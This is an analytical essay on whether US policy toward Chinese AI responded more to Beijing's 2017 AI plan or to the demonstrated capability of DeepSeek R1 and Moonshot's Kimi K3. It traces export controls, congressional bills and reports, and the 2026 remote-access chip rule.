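| 1. Statement | National Security Strategy and National Defense Strategy, which both discuss AI | Trump's "wake-up call" |
| 2. Letter, hearing or bill | Bills on an AI advisory committee and on foreign investment; a trade investigation of China | Letter to Waltz, House hearing, "DeepSeek Unmasked" and at least seven bills |
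| 3. Narrow binding rule | Trump's block on the sale of Lattice Semiconductor to a Chinese-backed buyer | DeepSeek bans on government devices |
| 4. Binding rule with a real cost to the United States | None | H20 licence requirement, which the government agreed to relax in the last week |

The response to R1 was clearly stronger. Nothing in the 2017 column directly responded to the AI plan, and some of it had earlier causes. In 2016, the Chinese-backed fund had agreed to buy Lattice, an American chip company, and the US government was already reviewing the deal when the plan came out. The investment bill also came from an older concern. In June 2017, a month before the plan, Yujia He cited a paper written for the Pentagon warning that Chinese investment in American AI start-ups could strengthen China's military.

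But a fair comparison has to apply the same test to 2025. If a measure counts only when officials named the event they were responding to, the R1 column also loses its only entry at step 4, because Nvidia did not mention DeepSeek when it gave the government's reasons for the H20 requirement. That leaves a set of device bans and a good deal of congressional activity in response to R1, compared with almost nothing in response to the AI plan. This difference is real but much smaller than the one in the table.

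The choice of six months also favours premise 3. A one-year comparison would include a costly US measure after the plan and make the response to R1 look less determined. On 6 July 2018, two weeks before the plan's first anniversary, the United States imposed its first large tariffs on Chinese technology products. In the second six months after R1's release, it adopted costly investment limits in the defence act but also retreated on chips. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, dates the rule that opened the Chinese market to the H200 to 13 January 2026, a week before R1's first anniversary.

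### What Washington did from 2018 to 2021

In May 2018 the White House hosted more than 100 people from government, universities and industry to discuss AI. Kratsios promised that the administration would not tell companies what to research, and announced a committee of senior officials to coordinate federal work. The meeting, which belongs at step 1, came almost ten months after China's AI plan.

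Stronger measures followed:

| Measure | Date | Step | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | June 2018 | 3 | Faster military use of AI |
| First tariffs on Chinese technology products | July 2018 | 4 | Forced technology transfer and theft, which officials linked to "Made in China 2025" |
| National Security Commission on AI | August 2018 | 2 | Advice on AI, security and competitiveness |
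| American AI Initiative | February 2019 | 3 | American leadership in AI |
| Entity List: Huawei | May 2019 | 4 | Evasion of sanctions on Iran |
| Entity List: eight Chinese technology companies, several of them AI developers | October 2019 | 3 | Repression in Xinjiang |
| Entity List: the chipmaker SMIC | December 2020 | 3 or 4, depending on lost sales | Support for China's military modernisation |

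Congress created the commission by law, but it ranks low because it could only make recommendations. Huawei's addition to the Entity List ranks higher than most because the company was a very large customer of American suppliers.

The tariffs are the best evidence from these years that Washington responded to an official Chinese plan, though that plan was "Made in China 2025" rather than the AI plan. The State Council issued "Made in China 2025" in 2015 to set goals for domestic production in advanced industries such as robotics and semiconductors. The US Trade Representative began investigating Chinese technology policy in August 2017 and published its findings in March 2018, citing the plan as evidence that forced technology transfers and state-backed acquisitions served a national strategy. When officials chose the first products for tariffs, they concentrated on industries that the plan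 was meant to help.

American importers pay these tariffs, and economists later found that Chinese exporters had cut their prices very little to compensate. The measure therefore belongs at step 4. But Trump had promised tariffs on China during his 2016 campaign, so he might have imposed them without the plan, with another justification.

Beijing behaved as though announcing "Made in China 2025" had harmed China. Premier Li Keqiang left the plan out of his annual report to the legislature in March 2019, after mentioning it in previous years. This fits Trager's argument about statements between rivals, because Li would have had less reason to omit the plan if announcing it had done China no harm.

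The Pentagon's AI centre and the American AI Initiative were meant to strengthen the United States rather than weaken China. Trump established the initiative through an executive order that directed agencies to prioritise AI in their research budgets, but the order provided no new money and did not name China. It was a modest response, especially compared with the programmes that followed Sputnik.

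The commission had more influence than its place on the scale implies. Eric Schmidt, who had treated China's targets as a serious forecast, became its chairman and could now advise Congress in an official role. In their final report in 2021, the commissioners warned that China had the talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They were also worried about semiconductors. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a law journal article, quotes a passage saying that an adversary that beat the United States in chips over the long term "could gain the upper hand in every domain of warfare".

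Other official bodies examined China's statements and its progress together. In June 2019, a commission that advises Congress on China held a hearing on what Lee (2019), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Thea Lee*, described as Beijing's "ambitions and progress" in AI and two other fields. This is a sensible way to judge a rival, but it makes it hard to separate the effect of China's statements from the effect of its capabilities.

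The Entity List additions were mostly a response to conduct rather than to statements on AI. The eight companies that BIS listed in October 2019 included SenseTime and Megvii, which made facial recognition software, and iFlytek, one of the four companies on China's AI "national team". Beijing had chosen iFlytek to carry out the 2017 plan, but BIS listed it because of the surveillance and detention of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, and might have done so even if China had never published an AI strategy.

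### Why the United States restricted chips in October 2022

The chip controls of October 2022 were far more ambitious than these earlier measures. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls them the most expansive export control action in decades. They covered chips, chip-making equipment, and the help Americans could give Chinese chip factories. That November, China's imports of chip-making equipment were down by 40%.

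*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rules, quotes Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, as saying that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030". She added that China had poured resources into supercomputing and was using these capabilities to watch its citizens and modernise its army. Beijing had announced the 2030 goal a little over five years earlier, and the goal now helped to justify the costliest American measure against Chinese AI.

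GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 review by the US Congress's audit office, reports that a senior BIS official, like Kendler, said China had set a goal of overtaking the United States and its allies, partly by dominating AI and semiconductors.

A press release explains a rule to the public but has no legal force. The reasons the law journal quotes from the rule itself concern how China could use advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design weapons, including nuclear ones, and track its citizens. GAO also reports that BIS restricted the activities of Americans in Chinese chip production because Chinese policies promoted military progress through partnerships with private companies, which made it difficult to know where a product would end up.

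Those partnerships, known as military-civil fusion, were declared Chinese policy as well as practice, and the State Council had included them in its AI plan. Official Chinese texts therefore also influenced the rule by giving American officials a reason to believe that a chip sold to an ordinary company might reach the army, even if the buyer promised otherwise.

Gregory Allen puts much more emphasis on Chinese actions in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published days after the rules came out. He lists provocations including corporate espionage, forced technology transfer, repression in Xinjiang and breaches of export controls. He describes one breach in detail. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling powerful Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university got the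 processors through shell companies and went on to build supercomputers that were among the world's best.

This case taught Washington about both Chinese conduct and Chinese capability. It also explains the breadth of the 2022 rule better than the AI plan does. If civilian companies pass chips on to the army despite a ban on sales to military buyers, a government that wants to prevent this has to restrict civilian sales too.

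The timing is another reason to doubt that the plan triggered the controls. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (December 2022) examines why the Biden administration acted when it did, and a goal published in 2017 cannot alone explain that timing. BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the rule in spring 2022, after receiving information from the National Security Council in January. They also used public comments on emerging technologies that BIS had collected in 2018.

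In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in important technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Only a year earlier, the AI commission had recommended a two-generation lead in chips.

The 2018 comments connect the rule to the period soon after China's plan. The Congressional Research Service also dates the US effort to tighten controls on advanced chips for China to 2018. The United States was building the legal means to restrict Chinese technology within about a year of the plan, though it didn't use them on this scale until four years later.

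China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 probably made its conduct more alarming to Washington, since a country that buys banned processors is a greater worry if it has also announced that ambition. The 2030 target would probably not have been enough on its own, because Washington had known about it for five years. BIS could have cited the supercomputers, the shell companies and the surveillance even if the plan had not existed. Officials can also cite a rival's ambitions to justify something they would have done anyway, and the 2030 goal was convenient because nobody could accuse them of inventing it.

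Kendler cited the 2030 goal, but no comparable statement in the public record links R1 to the H20 restriction. Judging by stated reasons, the case that a Chinese declaration prompted the costliest American measure is stronger than the case that DeepSeek's model prompted the smaller H20 restriction, which lasted three months. Premise 3 is therefore true only in the narrower sense that Washington was slow to respond to the 2017 plan and that its early response cost little.

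### What prompted China's plan

The Chinese plan was partly a response to foreign achievements. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that people in China have played for thousands of years. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player who was then the world's best, and Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of the match. The State Council published its plan two months later.

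An article from the Council on Foreign Relations calls the 2016 match China's Sputnik moment, because China learned from it that AI would be critical to economic and military power and that it was behind. The Chinese technology investor Kai-Fu Lee made the same comparison in an extract published by the Asia Society. If they are right, the Chinese government reacted to a program from an American-owned company much as the US government is supposed to have reacted to R1.

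Several publications support this account, but Axios, Quartz and an article carried by CNAS (2017) all rely on the same *New York Times* report. Quartz and the CNAS article identify the report's sources as two professors who had advised the Chinese government, but neither names them. Lawfare provides separate evidence about the army, reporting that AlphaGo's first victory appears to have led to high-level military seminars on what AI would mean for war.

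The Go matches can explain at most part of China's interest in AI. China's science minister, Wan Gang, announced in March 2017 that a national AI plan was coming, so Ke Jie's defeat that May cannot have prompted it. Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 could have, but Chinese interest in AI was older. Yujia He traces government support to 2006, when the State Council made intelligent robots and sensors a research priority. Four Chinese agencies issued a three-year AI programme two months after Lee lost, and they had probably begun drafting it before the match.

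American statements may have mattered as much to China's 2017 plan. Elsa Kania, who helped translate the plan, told Metz that US plans and policies released in 2016 were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. Metz found the Chinese document remarkably similar to the Obama White House's reports. The State Council wrote that the major developed countries were adopting AI strategies to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and gave this as a reason for China to act.

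The Obama administration's reports were not binding, and the next administration did little with them. China's leaders apparently took them seriously anyway. They saw the reports and AlphaGo's first victory within the same year, so one cannot tell from the 2017 plan which influenced them more.

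## Did DeepSeek cause the policy changes?

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Donald Trump began his second term, so everything his new administration did about AI came after R1, including things it would have done anyway. According to premise 4, the US government acted in 2025 because DeepSeek had demonstrated a capability, whereas in 2017 China had only announced an aim. That is true only if DeepSeek changed American policy and did so because of what its model could do.

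### What would show that DeepSeek mattered

R1 caused a policy change if, without R1, the government would have made the change later, in a weaker form, or not at all. The evidence is indirect because nobody can observe what the government would have done without R1.

Timing is the weakest evidence that DeepSeek caused a policy change. A response to R1 has to come after R1, but it should also come sooner than it would have in the ordinary course of government. Official documents that cite DeepSeek are better evidence, although officials can use a recent event to justify an older decision. The most useful evidence is what officials were planning before 20 January 2025, when R1 was released. R1 cannot be the source of plans they already had, though it could have sped them up or changed the details.

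A good deal was under way before the market noticed R1:

| Date in January 2025 | Measure | Reason to doubt that R1 caused it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips | BIS published it five days before R1 |
| 20 | Trade memorandum ordering a review of export controls | Trump signed it on the day R1 came out |
| 21 | Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion in data centres | Companies do not arrange such a project in a day |
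| 23 | Order for an AI action plan within 180 days | The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order |

DeepSeek's V3 had been public for almost three weeks when the first of these appeared, but a worldwide licensing system takes much longer than that to write. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also limits its new control on model weights to certain advanced closed-weight models, so the control would not have applied to an open-weight model such as R1.

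### Three measures

The H20 licence requirement, the AI Action Plan and the Pentagon's DeepSeek ban give quite different results.

| | H20 licence requirement | AI Action Plan | Pentagon ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time after R1 | 11 weeks | 6 months | 11 months |
| Names DeepSeek? | Not in the reasons Nvidia disclosed | No | Yes |
| Earlier plans | Export review; discussions under Biden | Order of 23 January | None for DeepSeek, but similar bans on other Chinese companies |
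| Did R1 cause it? | Perhaps in part | It may have influenced the contents | Yes, though mostly not through its test scores |

The timing of the H20 requirement is weak evidence that DeepSeek caused it. The government wrote to Nvidia on 9 April, eight days after the deadline that Trump had set in his trade memorandum for the results of the export review. Reuters had reported in late January that officials had been considering limits on the H20 since the Biden administration.

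New chip restrictions were also fairly common. After the first rule in October 2022, BIS tightened its controls in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025, or about once every nine months. If new restrictions came at random at that rate, about half of all six-month periods would include at least one.

This base rate gives a rough way to judge R1's contribution:

chance that R1 made the difference = (chance of a restriction with R1 − chance without R1) ÷ chance with R1

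Suppose the chance of a new restriction in the first half of 2025 was 50% without R1, and R1 raised it to 75%. If a restriction did come, the chance that R1 made the difference is 25 ÷ 75, or one in three. The 75% is invented, and the formula assumes that R1 did not lead officials to drop a restriction they would otherwise have imposed. Still, the example shows that R1 could have had a large influence on the decision even if the restriction would probably have come without it.

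The White House published the AI Action Plan one day after the 180-day deadline, so DeepSeek did not affect its timing. R1 is a more plausible influence on the plan's contents, especially its support for American open models and its instruction to CAISI to study Chinese ones.

DeepSeek caused the Pentagon ban, because Congress wrote the company's name into the law. But the earlier bans on TikTok and Huawei show that Congress did not need evidence of a near-frontier model to pass such a ban. R1's ability mattered indirectly, since fewer Americans would have downloaded a poor chatbot.

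The government's handling of its own test of R1 counts against premise 4. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release. The Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. This is one person's recollection, in an article arguing for faster testing. If it is accurate, the department that runs export controls had direct evidence of R1's ability at about the time of the market crash and was slow to use it.

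### Other reasons why 2025 was different from 2017

AI mattered far more in 2025 than when China published its 2017 plan. At that time, ChatGPT was more than five years away and few voters had any reason to care about language models. By 2025, AI accounted for a large part of the US stock market's value, so any Chinese AI news would have attracted more attention in Washington.

One way to hold this constant is to compare R1 with a Chinese *statement* from the same year, such as Xi Jinping's remarks at the Politburo session on AI in April 2025. Officials linked no binding American measure to them. This favours premise 4, but only slightly, because the remarks contained little news. Xi had said similar things in 2018, whereas R1 surprised almost everyone outside the field.

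Washington also had better tools. It had no controls on AI chips in 2017, but by 2025 BIS could restrict the H20 with a letter to Nvidia. The same level of concern will produce more action when acting is easier. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes the controls since October 2022 as expanding progressively, "albeit in fits and starts", which is consistent with an expansion that would have continued without DeepSeek.

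The effect of R1 is hardest to separate from that of the change of president, because DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. New administrations review the policies they inherit, and Trump's would have issued orders on trade and AI that month whatever DeepSeek did. Comparing policy before and after that date therefore measures the combined effect of R1 and the new administration.

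Trade bargaining explains what happened next better than any of these. Besides relaxing the H20 requirement, the administration suspended the Affiliates Rule only six weeks after issuing it, though Chinese AI had not become any weaker in the meantime. The suspension was for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused Trump in September 2026 of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that it had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Neither side is neutral, but the reversals are documented.

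Lobbying contributed too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, seldom visited Washington before 2025, but then repeatedly pressed the administration to let American companies compete in China. *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (Mollman, 2026) credits him with getting some restrictions loosened. Bargaining and lobbying do not explain why the government restricted the H20 in the first place, unless officials always meant to trade the restriction away.

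### Opposite lessons from the same model

If R1's capability determined the American response, people who accepted that the model was good should have wanted roughly similar policies. They did not. Each proposal needed a further assumption that R1 could not supply:

| Proposal | Who made it | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | Amodei; Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi | More chips would have taken DeepSeek further |
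| Less regulation | Sacks; OpenAI | American rules were holding American companies back |
| American open models | The White House, in its Action Plan | The world will build on whichever good open model is available |
| Bans on Chinese AI | Gottheimer and LaHood; Hawley | The danger depends on who made the model |
| Cooperation with China | Goldstein and Salib | Both countries fear losing more than they want to win |

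OpenAI drew several of these lessons in the suggestions for the Action Plan that it sent the White House on 13 March 2025. It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and wrote that the model showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It compared DeepSeek with Huawei and warned against building on its models in critical infrastructure, because Beijing could compel the company to manipulate them.

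OpenAI then asked for federal relief from state AI laws, an export policy that would spread American AI abroad, and a legal right to train models on copyrighted material. It argued that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not. Newspapers and authors had been suing OpenAI over such training since 2023. The company therefore had a strong commercial interest in winning the copyright argument before R1 existed, and R1 gave it a national security reason as well.

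OpenAI's description of DeepSeek as state-controlled also went further than the public evidence about a company owned by a hedge fund.

#### The case for calling off the race

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib came to the opposite conclusion from most of Washington. They argue that R1 does not prove that China has caught up, because OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, and DeepSeek may have copied from American models. But if China has caught up, they argue, the United States should race less.

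They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might sensibly run, but two runners who start together would do better to cancel the race.

The reasoning fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *W* the gain from winning and *L* the loss from losing, and count a cancelled race as zero. Racing is worthwhile only if:

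p × W > (1 − p) × L

Suppose losing the AI race is three times as bad as winning it is good. Racing is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeds 75%. An official who lowered their estimate of America's chances from 90% to 60% after R1 would go from favoring a race to favoring a truce. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how the same news about China's strength can be a reason to compete harder or to stop competing.

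Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that a bigger lead may be worth disproportionately more, since an AI advantage could compound. They reply that when two countries are level, extra effort gains the least and the rival can match it.

Amodei would presumably dispute that last step. If the United States can raise its chances by withholding chips, then *p* depends partly on policy, and a worried official might try to push it back above 75%. Goldstein and Salib's first point also weakens their second, because if America was still a generation ahead, as they suggest, then by their own argument it had less reason to stop.

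Cancelling the race would require both countries to cooperate. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, in which the two countries would share profits and control equally. It would have to stay at the frontier so that neither country gained much by working in secret. For verification, they point to New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, and argue that the largest AI projects need conspicuous industrial sites. That is probably true of the very largest projects, but DeepSeek's success with a modest cluster made it harder to be confident that inspectors would find everything that mattered. Goldstein and Salib respond that the same methods would produce far better models on a massive cluster, so the biggest sites would still be the most important to monitor.

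Most of the politicians and companies on this list used R1 to argue for something they already wanted. R1 made Chinese AI an urgent subject in Washington but had much less effect on the choice of policies.

### Kimi K3 as a second test

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is a cleaner test than R1 of whether demonstrated capability drives American policy. By then the president had been in office for 18 months, the chip controls were in place and AI was already a central political subject. If capability does drive policy, the response to K3 should have been at least as strong as the response to R1.

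The talk was certainly as strong. Nusca (2026) wrote in *What will the White House do about China's new open weight AI*, five days after the release, "It's the shock of DeepSeek R1 all over again." David Sacks, who had given up the title of AI czar but still advised the White House, reacted the next day by blaming bans on new data centres and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

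Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios notes that Sacks's post can be read as a reply to this proposal, and that he had championed the approach in his post for years. In January 2025 he had cited R1 to argue against Biden's safety order, so he had reached the same conclusion in response to a different company's model.

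People in his circle disagreed about what K3 meant. Sacks criticised an analysis by Dean Ball, who had argued in 2025 that R1 did not invalidate the chip controls and now worked for OpenAI. Ball objected, and a Pentagon under secretary called Ball a "supreme idiot". Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, endorsed a call to leave the matter to the free market.

#### The accusations against Moonshot

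About a week after the release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of running an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale, including Anthropic's Fable, and switching between access methods to avoid detection. He also said it had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. The GB300 is one of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. Kratsios published no evidence, and Moonshot did not respond to The Next Web's request for comment (*White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*). Moonshot had not disclosed which chips it trained on, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026).

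The two parts of the chip accusation differ legally, because buying the servers would have required a licence but renting time on someone else's servers might not have. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had taken the position since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. If Moonshot only rented the chips in Thailand, it may have used a gap in the rules rather than broken them.

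Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List "will be on the table". In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Commerce Ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that China would take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed its interests. CSET observes that the ministry denied distillation by Chinese companies while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

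The ministry's best argument was that some Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for copying to explain them. This has some force for the basic training of a very large model, which takes months, but much less for the final stages. By DeepSeek's figures, turning V3 into R1 would have taken its cluster about three days. A company with a strong base model of its own could add a rival's reasoning to it quite quickly.

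#### The argument over a ban

K3 also started a debate about banning Chinese models. Nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to the government asking it not to cut off their access, and the Chinese ministry cited their letter. Huang said that excellent open models should be used. The former State Department official writing in Just Security called the status quo untenable but thought a rushed ban would fail, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The official proposed public tests first, then standards, and only then restrictions on American companies that host Chinese models. Those restrictions would rely on the legal authority that the government used in 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company.

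Very little of this became policy. American and British testers published a joint assessment of K3 within days, compared with months for R1. Bessent's Entity List threat was still unfulfilled in mid-October, and in November two House committees were still recommending that Washington penalize distillation.

The Department of Homeland Security did issue a binding order that autumn, but it was about DeepSeek. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) welcomed the ban, which covers all civilian federal agencies, on 19 October, 21 months after R1 and three months after K3. The order followed the security agencies' September advisory and a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. Either is a more likely trigger than R1, which dates from January 2025. The order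 belongs at step 3 of the response scale, with the earlier device bans.

A demonstration that by some estimates brought China within weeks of the frontier drew accusations and threats, but no costly measure in its first three months. The H20 requirement, by contrast, had followed R1 within three months. Trade bargaining could again explain the restraint, since Xi was due in Washington for a state visit in September and the administration had a truce to protect.

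A defender of premise 4 could reasonably answer that K3 was less surprising than R1. People who already believed that Chinese laboratories could build near-frontier models changed their minds less after K3, so policy should have changed less too. But this answer makes the policy response depend on surprise, which is a significant concession because a threat doesn't become smaller when people get used to it.

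### The remote-access rule

Four months after K3, the government did adopt a rule that could cost American companies a lot of money. BIS (2026) announced on 15 November that it would restrict remote access to advanced chips, and the rule took effect on 19 November. The rule closes the gap left by BIS's old position on cloud computing.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is Chinese. The threshold is 12 million units of BIS's performance measure, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 units each. The H800 cluster on which DeepSeek said it trained V3 would be at about 2.7 times the limit, since the H800 has nearly the same raw speed as the H200. Data centres cannot easily avoid the limit by splitting work between sites, because the rule adds together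 sites that operate as one system.

BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for many industries. The rule probably belongs at step 4, though its cost will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

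#### The Nvidia scandal

Many people connected the rule with a scandal at Nvidia. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese executive had been passing information to Beijing. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, and links to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of steering Nvidia chips to China. *AI and spies* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November. AsiaOne's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip* (2026) cites a report by *The Information* that the relationship had helped at least $7.5 billion worth of chips reach Chinese firms.

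China called the spying claims baseless, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe secrets had been compromised. Mollman stresses that no public evidence establishes that Huang knowingly acted for China or knew of any intelligence role. Megaspeed said it was investigating its own compliance with the export rules.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The dates fit, with only 17 days between the first report and the announcement. But 17 days is a very short time in which to write a complicated rule, and officials had been working on the problem for much longer:

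- In late 2024, before R1, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed. An official who visited one of its data centres in Malaysia found Nvidia equipment still in boxes.
- In January 2026 BIS's H200 rule, published in the Federal Register, required licence applicants to list remote users in China.
- The May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries restated a requirement from 2023, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

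Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing it and that it could help the department answer its critics. Most likely, the rule's contents came from earlier plans, and the scandal determined when it was issued. There is a hint of this in BIS's announcement, which describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is odd, because BIS normally writes export rules itself. The White House may have lost patience with the Commerce Department, though BIS did not explain the arrangement.

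K3 could have contributed too. Kratsios had complained in July about chips in Thailand, which is one of the five countries in the rule. Megaspeed's business would explain why Singapore and Malaysia were included. Neither case obviously explains Brazil's inclusion, so officials were probably working from a wider list of diversion risks. BIS did not mention K3 in its announcement and gave the growth of cloud computing as its reason for the rule. In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chair, John Moolenaar, spoke of loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

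Trade bargaining doesn't explain this rule well. China had extended its side of the truce only six days before BIS's announcement, and the administration went ahead anyway. By then, leaving the gap open had become politically damaging at home.

The Megaspeed scandal's effect on Congress is easier to see. In September the main chip bills had bipartisan support and were in the annual defence bill, but that bill was stuck until after the elections and industry groups were lobbying to remove the chip measures. By 24 November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported a possible veto-proof majority. Tom Cotton, a Republican sponsor of one of the bills, called the Megaspeed affair "just the tip of the iceberg".

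None of these bills had become law by early December, but an alleged case of smuggling and espionage did more to advance them in four weeks than K3's benchmark scores had in three months. That progress was a response to what people connected with China had allegedly done, and premise 4 does not distinguish this from a response to what Chinese engineers can build.

### The House report on Chinese open models

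On 20 November 2026 the House select committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had opened the inquiry in April with letters to the rental company Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. K3 cannot have prompted the inquiry, because it came out in July. The committees added the delivery company DoorDash that same month, but the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) does not link this to K3's release.

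The committees found that Chinese models had spread further than sales figures suggest. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that one of them would take six months to replace, though it could drop most of the others almost at once. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, because the models are free to download. Anysphere had built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, and this became public only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

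Both companies run the models in the United States, and the committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of users' data going to China. Their main worry was dependence, and they compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion replacing.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendations are not binding, so the report is at step 2.

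Capability is more prominent here than in "DeepSeek Unmasked". The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner wrote that Americans could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in critical areas, above all in cyberattacks. Their example was a Zhipu model that an American developer had tested in September. It could build complete software exploits about as well as an American model whose maker had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

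The committees also relied on Chinese official texts. They cited the State Council's instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and writing by researchers at a state academy about using cheap exports to bind foreign users to Chinese technology. The committees took these texts as the explanation for why the models were free, and saw Airbnb's and DoorDash's records as a sign that the strategy was working.
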